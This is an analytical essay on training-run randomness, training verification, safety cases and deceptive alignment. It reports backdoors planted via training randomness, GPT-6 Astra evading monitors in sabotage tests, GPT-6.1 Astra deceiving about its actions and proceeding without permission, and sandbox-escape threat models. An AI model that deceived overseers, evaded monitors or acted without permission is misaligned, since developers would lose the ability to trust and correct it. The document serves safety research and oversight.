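Lucky runs are a particular problem for training methods that add noise to protect the privacy of the training data. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) tried 11 such methods and reproduced results consistent with the originals for all of them. On new datasets or architectures, only seven fully delivered the improvements their papers claimed. Results from a single run were among the weaknesses of the other four, and narrow sets of tests also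 contributed.

### A trainer who chooses the randomness

The trainer may also want a faulty model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some learning methods and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a fault by tampering only with the training randomness.

A most-runs claim assumes that the random values are drawn honestly, so it gives no protection against a trainer who can choose them, however small the failure probability δ is. Even if only 1 run in 10^100 would fail by chance, a trainer who can construct values that cause failure gets a failing run every time. An average claim has the same weakness. An all-runs claim still holds, but only if it covers every value the trainer could substitute, including values that an honest generator would almost never produce.

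A trainer without such a construction would have to search for a run that fails. If 1 run in 1,000 fails, this takes about 1,000 runs on average, which is realistic for short fine-tuning runs but not for large-scale pretraining. In ARC's example of unlucky weights, the search was part of the training algorithm, so someone who watched training could record it, but a search done before the official run would not appear in a record of that run.

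### Checking that nobody chose the seed

A third party can rule out a chosen seed if the seed depends on a random value that did not exist when the developer fixed the recipe. Such values can come from a randomness beacon, a public service that releases new random numbers at regular intervals. The beacon of NIST, the US standards institute, releases 512 random bits every minute, according to *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025). *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes how auditors can use this beacon to draw samples. The same steps would work for a training seed:

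1. The developer publishes a statement S, such as a hash of the complete recipe.
2. The beacon later releases a random value R.
3. The developer calculates the seed as the hash of S followed by R.

Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the developer couldn't have known the seed when publishing S. But the method requires trust in the beacon. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) points out that users have no general guarantee that a value is fresh if everyone operating the beacon is corrupt. Combining several beacons reduces this risk, because the result is random if at least one beacon is random and no operator can choose a value after seeing the others.

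A developer could still start many runs, each with its own statement and beacon value, and show the auditor only one. Changing an unimportant setting is enough to create a new statement. Preventing this would require the developer to register every run publicly and account for the abandoned ones.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a seed that depends on the training data. The trainer hashes every data point, then hashes the results together with a 32-bit number. Changing a single bit of the data completely changes the initial weights and the data order, which makes it much harder to invent a false history for an existing model. But the trainer picks the 32-bit number, which allows them to run several experiments and also leaves them about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. Replacing that number with a later beacon value would remove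 this choice.

### Re-running parts of the training

Even if a seed was chosen honestly, the auditor also needs evidence about the run itself to show that the trainer used that seed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) builds on the fact that the settings, seed and sequence of data almost completely determine the final weights. The trainer saves checkpoints during training, and the verifier repeats only some of the segments between them.

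Choi and colleagues developed this idea into a set of tests. The trainer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data, code, settings and saved checkpoints. The verifier can calculate the initial weights and data order from the seed without any training. To check a segment that starts at weights W and supposedly ends at W′, the verifier repeats it, obtains weights V, and calculates

error = ‖V − W′‖ / [(‖V − W‖ + ‖W′ − W‖)/2],

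where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The segment passes if the error is small.

A model briefly remembers recent training data better than other text, which allows a test that takes less compute than re-running the training. If a checkpoint shows no such memory of the data that supposedly came just before it, the transcript is suspect. Applied to 1% of the data, these lighter checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. They can't detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Re-running can detect it, but may miss a modest amount of data added in only a few segments. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist in advance.

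A verifier who repeats a random 1% of the training steps will miss a single false step 99% of the time. There must be 299 false steps for the verifier to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the trainer chose the seed for its outcome but then followed the recipe, every step is genuine, so repeating steps won't reveal the choice. A complete check therefore needs both the transcript and a rule for choosing the seed.

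In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the work of keeping such a record. Their system signs an entry for every weight update, with short fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after, and repeats about 1% of the updates. The verifier holds the true starting weights. With this system, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long. In their experiments, the system almost always detected undeclared data once there was enough of it to poison a model, whereas the statistical check from Choi and colleagues missed added data. The practical version relies on a scrambled program on the trainer's computer, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't forge or alter.

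Transcripts also contain data and weights that developers want to keep secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running parts of training in a data centre that both sides trust. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the trainer publish a digest of the starting weights, a seed and a cryptographic proof of the training. Cryptographic proofs can keep the data private but are slow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, cite a system that took 22 minutes to run one training step on 16 inputs.

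### What hardware noise does to these checks

Rounding errors can make runs from the same seed diverge, so an honest re-run may not match the transcript exactly. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest trainer can hide changes within that tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers forged records for an earlier scheme of this kind. They also found that different types of GPU produced different weights even with the same seed, the same software and deterministic settings.

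Hardware noise gives a trainer another way to select a run. They could repeat the run several times from the approved beacon seed, get a different model each time, and keep the one they want, along with its genuine transcript.

Exact reproduction solves both problems. In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each operation. Two GPUs then usually agree, except when a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one rounds up and the other down. The trainer records the rounding direction in these cases, and the auditor copies it. The method produced identical weights on three types of GPU for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The auditor has to repeat the whole run, but if the results differ, a binary search can find the first disagreement among, for example, 1,000 saved checkpoints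 in about ten comparisons.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fix the order of every sum, so they don't need a rounding record. They also had to replace the usual random number generators, because processors and GPUs from different makers turn the same seed into different numbers. In their system, each random number depends only on the seed and that number's position in the sequence. They work at Gensyn, a company that develops software for verifiable training.

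They used the system to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. An auditor can repeat any step on a single ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit, so many auditors could share the work of checking the whole run. Training was about five times slower than with standard software on the same six machines. Partly because of this slowdown, the model was trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scored worse on standard tests.

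An exact replay shows that the published recipe and seed produced the published weights, but not how the developer chose the seed. If the seed also came from a beacon and the developer has accounted for every registered run, the auditor can treat the model as a random draw from the recipe. The chance that it came from a failing run is then δ again, as in the most-runs claim.

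## Judging a frontier model that is trained once

Developers rarely have the computing power to fully train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) more than once. If that one run shows no failure, as many as 95% of runs could still fail. When developers call such a model safe, they rely on tests of the model itself, experience with other models, or an argument about how training works.

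### What system cards establish

A system card is a developer's report on a new model and its safety tests. Its findings mostly concern one checkpoint. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra that September, compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra harder to jailbreak and better at staying within the scope of its task. The overview does not mention repeating any stage of training with another seed.

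That omission matters little to someone who will use only this checkpoint. But OpenAI also credits the better alignment to changes in the recipe, from the pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning (RL). One run of each recipe isn't enough to separate the effect of those changes from chance variation between runs, and testing 54,000 tasks reduces only the sampling error. Chance is unlikely to explain all of an improvement large enough to halve the flags, but calculating how unlikely would require an estimate of the spread between runs.

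OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier rounds. This comparison tends to favour any new model. OpenAI also ran new automated attacks on Astra itself, and these results deserve more weight because they avoid that bias.

The evidence about a checkpoint can change while its weights stay the same. By late September, OpenAI (2026) had corrected some of Astra's results on a health benchmark because of a misconfigured test. OpenAI had also updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions.

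Results transfer most easily when two products share one trained model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The two were not trained separately, so tests of the underlying model are relevant to both, but the safeguards need their own tests.

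The inference is weaker in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). Anthropic had already assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. The card reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. The capability comparison helps to set an upper limit on estimates of the damage Opus 5 could do. It gives little information about Opus 5's aims, so the argument about those aims depends on tests of Opus 5 itself.

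A new version can also be worse than its predecessor. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In tests, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for additional RL runs. The resulting models would all come from one pretraining run, so any fault that began there could affect all of them. If one of them passes the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, that single success won't show whether the improvement came from a better recipe or from chance.

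### Arguing for safety before the run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. Anthropic has proposed that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system.

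Before training, such a bound has to cover every model the run might produce, weighted by how likely each one is. The developer can argue either that few runs would produce a dangerous model or that the safeguards would hold whichever model the run produced.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) combines both arguments. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier RL run, and describes full safety cases as an aspiration. The guidelines cover RL training but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Each of the three technical safeguards depends on the run going as expected in some respect.

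| Safeguard | What OpenAI recommends | What has to be true of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | People and AI agents review the training tasks, repair those a model could cheat on, and tune the graders to penalise cheating | Removing the known rewards for misbehaviour is enough to stop most runs from learning it |
| Containment | OpenAI attacks its own sandboxes, using checkpoints from frontier runs, and closes the gaps | Later checkpoints do not find escapes that the attacking checkpoints missed |
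| Monitoring | A live system looks for misaligned actions and pauses the run if nobody answers a priority alert | The model's misbehaviour is of a kind that the monitor can recognise |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that alignment is less certain during training, so the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring at that stage. It also concludes that frontier training should have no live internet access. This is sensible when there is only one run, because a sandbox that no model from the recipe could escape would protect against every possible run, including those that produce badly misaligned models. Showing that a sandbox is that strong requires an upper bound on the models' capabilities, which is easier to estimate in advance than their aims but still uncertain.

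Combining several safeguards can make the risk small, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose 10% of runs would produce a model that tries to escape, the sandbox fails against 5% of those models, and the monitor misses 10% of escapes. If the sandbox and the monitor fail independently, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.05%. If every model that defeats the sandbox also evades the monitor, the chance is 0.5%.

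There is some reason to worry about the second case. OpenAI's overview of Astra reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage tasks. Astra also controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. OpenAI notes that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. They therefore don't establish how often Astra would try to do so unprompted.

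Monitoring also takes time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. Staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A safety case that relies on this procedure must show that a model could do little harm in about an hour.

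The guidelines add human checks on the argument. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, explains that a member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and estimates the risk independently. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause all related training. These checks make it more likely that someone will notice a hidden assumption, though they don't supply a probability.

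Most of these decisions will concern a run that has already started. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting misalignment flags throughout RL training and using them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. The safety case then starts from an existing checkpoint and has to cover only the ways training might continue. That is a much narrower set than all runs of the recipe, but it still includes continuations in which the model becomes more capable and learns to hide what it does.

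### A safety case with an error bound

The UK AI Security Institute has published a more mathematical approach. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two copies of a model argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. The hope is that honesty becomes the best strategy because each copy has a reason to expose the other's errors. The case depends on four claims:

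1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives honest answers most of the time.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the agent from becoming much less honest.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The argument aims to bound the share of bad outputs, so it depends heavily on the fourth claim. If at most 1% of outputs are bad and the agent produces 10,000 of them, up to 100 may be bad. That is tolerable if serious sabotage would take thousands of false results, but it doesn't prevent sabotage that needs only one.

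The first claim is true only if training succeeds. The agent improves only at strategies that it tries, and a capable agent might avoid trying honest arguments so that training never rewards them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues therefore list exploration guarantees, which are assurances that the agent has tried enough of the good strategies during training, among the problems that researchers still need to solve.

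After training, a developer could look in the run's records for evidence of exploration, which would support a claim about the checkpoint. Before training, the developer would have to show that most runs of the recipe explore enough, and nobody yet knows how to show this for a large model.

### When one model's evidence counts for another

European rules let some evidence pass from one model to another. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed and accepted. One benefit for a model in this category is an exemption from independent external evaluation of the risk in question. The main conditions are roughly as follows:

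- The developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, uses or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

None of these conditions mentions the training seed or depends on whether the two models come from the same recipe. The Code compares finished models. OpenAI's process is similar, since the assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has deployed to the public and, in some cases, to models it uses internally.

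A model retrained from the same recipe could probably qualify for the exemption, because its architecture and safeguards would be the same and the developer would have no obvious reason to foresee a new kind of harm. But the exemption depends on what the developer "knows", and retraining can change which harmful requests a model answers while barely affecting its average scores. A developer who runs only the lightweight benchmarks might therefore never learn of a difference that matters. Suppose 10% of runs have a fault that only an expensive external evaluation can find. Even if the reference model passes that evaluation, the retrained model has a 10% chance of having the fault, and the exemption removes the test that would reveal it.

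The benchmark condition can also reject a model that is just as safe. If two runs differ only by chance, the new one has about an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. With five independent benchmarks and no margin for error, it would meet the condition 1 time in 32. A margin of two standard deviations of the difference between runs would raise that chance to about 89%. Choosing such a margin requires an estimate of the variation between runs, which a developer who has trained only one model doesn't have.

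The listed conditions include behavioural tendencies, so evidence that these tendencies vary between training runs of the same recipe should count against the exemption. Under a stricter reading of the Code, the developer would have to look for that evidence before claiming similarity.

### Whether runs converge

Developers hope to learn about a large run from smaller ones. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run while it used smaller-scale training to assess model behaviour and gather more evidence of alignment, Help Net Security reported. Such evidence is useful if the small runs and the large one have the same faults, and if repeated runs would produce similar models.

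Alignment researchers discuss the second condition as *path dependence*, the degree to which the details of training determine how the final model behaves. When path dependence is high, what the network happens to learn early shapes what it learns later, so two runs can produce quite different models. When it is low, runs that learn different things early still end with much the same solution, sometimes because the network discards what it learned before.

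The term covers both how well the middle of a run predicts its end and how well one run predicts another, and the answers can differ. A chance event in the first 1% of training might permanently settle a model's character, which would make early tests reliable for that run but uninformative about the next. Alternatively, every run might reorganise the model in the same way near the end, so that early tests would be misleading but one finished model would be a good guide to others.

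The distinction matters most for deceptive models, which behave well in training because they expect this to serve some other aim. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, analyses both possibilities in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). If the path training takes matters, the outcome depends on what the model learns first. A model may keep the intended aims if it acquires them before it understands that it is in training. But if it understands this while its aims are still wrong, it could start to behave well for strategic reasons, and training would then have little to correct.

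If the training path doesn't matter, the question is which kind of well-behaved model training favours overall. Hubinger suggests that deceptive models may be relatively simple, because almost any long-term aim gives a model a reason to behave well while it is being watched. He takes deception seriously whether or not the path matters.

If training runs converge on the same behaviour, a thorough study of one model would apply to the others. But if that model is deceptive, so are the rest, and retraining can't help. Other companies with similar recipes might end up with the same fault. If runs diverge, some of the models may be sound, and a developer can find one by retraining after a failed test, if the test is good enough. But each model then needs its own tests, and a company that copies the method behind a competitor's safe model can't assume that its own model will be safe.

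A single probability can hide which of these a person has in mind. Suppose someone puts the chance of a deceptive model at 25%. They might mean that a quarter of runs produce one. They might instead mean that either every run does or none does, with a 25% chance that every run does. For the next run alone, the two beliefs are equivalent. They come apart once developers train several models, as long as a perfect test for deception exists. If the two beliefs start out equally likely, the chance that the next model is deceptive changes as follows:

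| Models tested so far | Chance that the next one is deceptive |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| One, and it is sound | 12.5% |
| Ten, and all are sound | 1.7% |
| Ten, of which one is deceptive | 25% |

The last row follows because seeing both sound and deceptive models rules out the belief that all runs are alike. The table also shows how much the value of evidence from one run depends on a second belief, about whether runs converge. Someone certain that runs converge would put the chance of failure at zero after seeing one sound model, whereas someone certain that a quarter of all runs fail would keep it at 25% however many sound models they saw. In practice, a long series of sound models should make the second person doubt the 25% figure.

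In experiments with small models, some behaviours vary more between training runs than others. Repeated pretraining has produced models with nearly equal scores on ordinary tests but partly different weaknesses to jailbreaks. Average abilities may therefore be similar across runs while rare failures, which matter more for safety, differ.

Small runs also can't reveal behaviour that only larger models are capable of. A model has to understand its situation and plan ahead to be deceptive in Hubinger's sense. If small models can't do this, 299 of them will show no deception even if every large run would produce it. That result would bound the rate of deception for the small recipe but would be no evidence about the large one. Small runs are more informative about faults that already appear at that scale, such as a training task that rewards cheating. Repairing the task removes that incentive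 from the large run too, although the larger model may find ways to cheat that the small one couldn't.

### Counting arguments about scheming

Some researchers have tried to estimate the chance of deception without training a model. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "scheming" to mean that an AI system performs well in training in order to gain power later. He puts the probability of this at roughly 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

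One of his main reasons is a counting argument. A system without hidden aims needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. A schemer can have any of a huge number of long-term goals, because nearly all would give it a reason to perform well for now. Schemers therefore, in some sense, outnumber non-schemers among the systems that training might select.

Carlsmith doesn't claim to know how to count these systems or how likely training is to reach each of them. He relies on a looser version of the argument, in which the many ways to become a schemer justify taking the possibility seriously unless there is a reason to think training avoids them. One such reason he considers is that a schemer has to spend effort working out how to behave, and training might favour systems that don't have to.

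In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the argument because the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never work. For any training set, far more functions fit the examples and give wrong answers elsewhere than fit the examples and generalise. Trained networks generalise anyway, so the number of possible outcomes is a poor guide to what training produces. They also argue that a network's goals are patterns in its behaviour, which training shapes directly, rather than a separate component that training fills with one of many options. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

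Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights instead of functions. Few settings produce a function that merely memorises its training data, because such a function needs a long, specific description. Functions that generalise are often simpler, and many more settings produce each of them. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks generalise, and it might still favour schemers if their goals are simple to represent.

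This reply saves the general method, but Carlsmith's conclusion remains unsupported because nobody has measured how much of weight space schemers occupy. The nearest measurement is Scherlis and Belrose's comparison of normal and "poisoned" image classifiers, which have no long-term goals, so the result transfers poorly to schemers. Even an exact measurement would give the wrong probability if training reaches some regions more often than their volume implies.

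The success of neural networks on new data doesn't show that scheming is unlikely either. Networks generalise well to inputs like their training data, and a schemer would too, because performing well in training is part of its strategy. The dispute is about what a model does when it has an opportunity that never arose in training. The 100 fine-tuned BERT models of McCoy and colleagues behaved very differently from each other on inputs unlike their training data, which is a reason to distrust any argument that infers one kind of model directly from good training performance. Belrose and Pope's criticism succeeds against the simple count over functions, but their figure of 0.1% needs further support, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare.

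The two estimates differ by a factor of 250, but repeated runs could only partly distinguish them. If each run has an independent chance of producing a schemer, eleven non-scheming models in a row would rule out a rate of 25% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take 2,995 in a row. If all runs of a recipe have the same outcome, one well-understood model would show whether that recipe produces schemers.

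### Evidence that could separate the two views

Researchers can test for convergence before any model is found to scheme. The most direct experiment is to retrain a model from several seeds and compare how the resulting models behave on unusual inputs. Another is to copy a partly trained model and finish training each copy with different random choices.

| Experiment | Expected if runs converge | Expected if runs diverge |
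|---|---|---|
| Train from several seeds and test on unusual inputs | The models share most of their faults | The faults differ, and the models may fall into distinct groups |
| Split one run into several copies and finish each separately | The copies behave alike even if the split came early | The copies behave alike only if the split came late |
| Repeat both experiments at several sizes | Differences stay small or shrink with size | Differences persist or grow |

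Splitting a run is more practical for a frontier model because the developer pays for the expensive first part only once. If the copies behave the same way, either the behaviour was already settled at the split or training produces it whatever the seed. Only training again from a new seed can distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI repeated one of its planned RL runs on the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra, changing only the seed, the results could provide some of this evidence.

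OpenAI's guidelines already ask for something close to these experiments after a serious incident. According to 卜, researchers should look for the cause of the misalignment through targeted ablations, which remove one ingredient at a time, or through resampling. If the behaviour disappears after an ablation, the removed ingredient may have caused it, but the behaviour might also have disappeared on an unchanged rerun. Repeating the original training a few times would show how often that happens.

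All these comparisons need a test that detects the fault. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports that models that often reason about what a test is measuring unexpectedly respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. Such a test could show whether two runs differ even though it gives the wrong failure rate for both, so it is more useful for studying convergence than for certifying a model.

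Outside assessors will soon see more of the training process. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four organisations, including the evaluator METR, which will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internals of neural networks, will analyse models while they train.

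*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess. They are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first is the most likely to apply to a future run, since that run might use the same training tasks and graders. The other three are about existing models, so a retrained model would need to be checked again.

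Apollo will have access to checkpoints from different points in training. These can show when a behaviour appeared and whether it lasted, which is evidence about how well the middle of a run predicts its end. Because they come from a single run, they can't show whether the next run would follow the same course.
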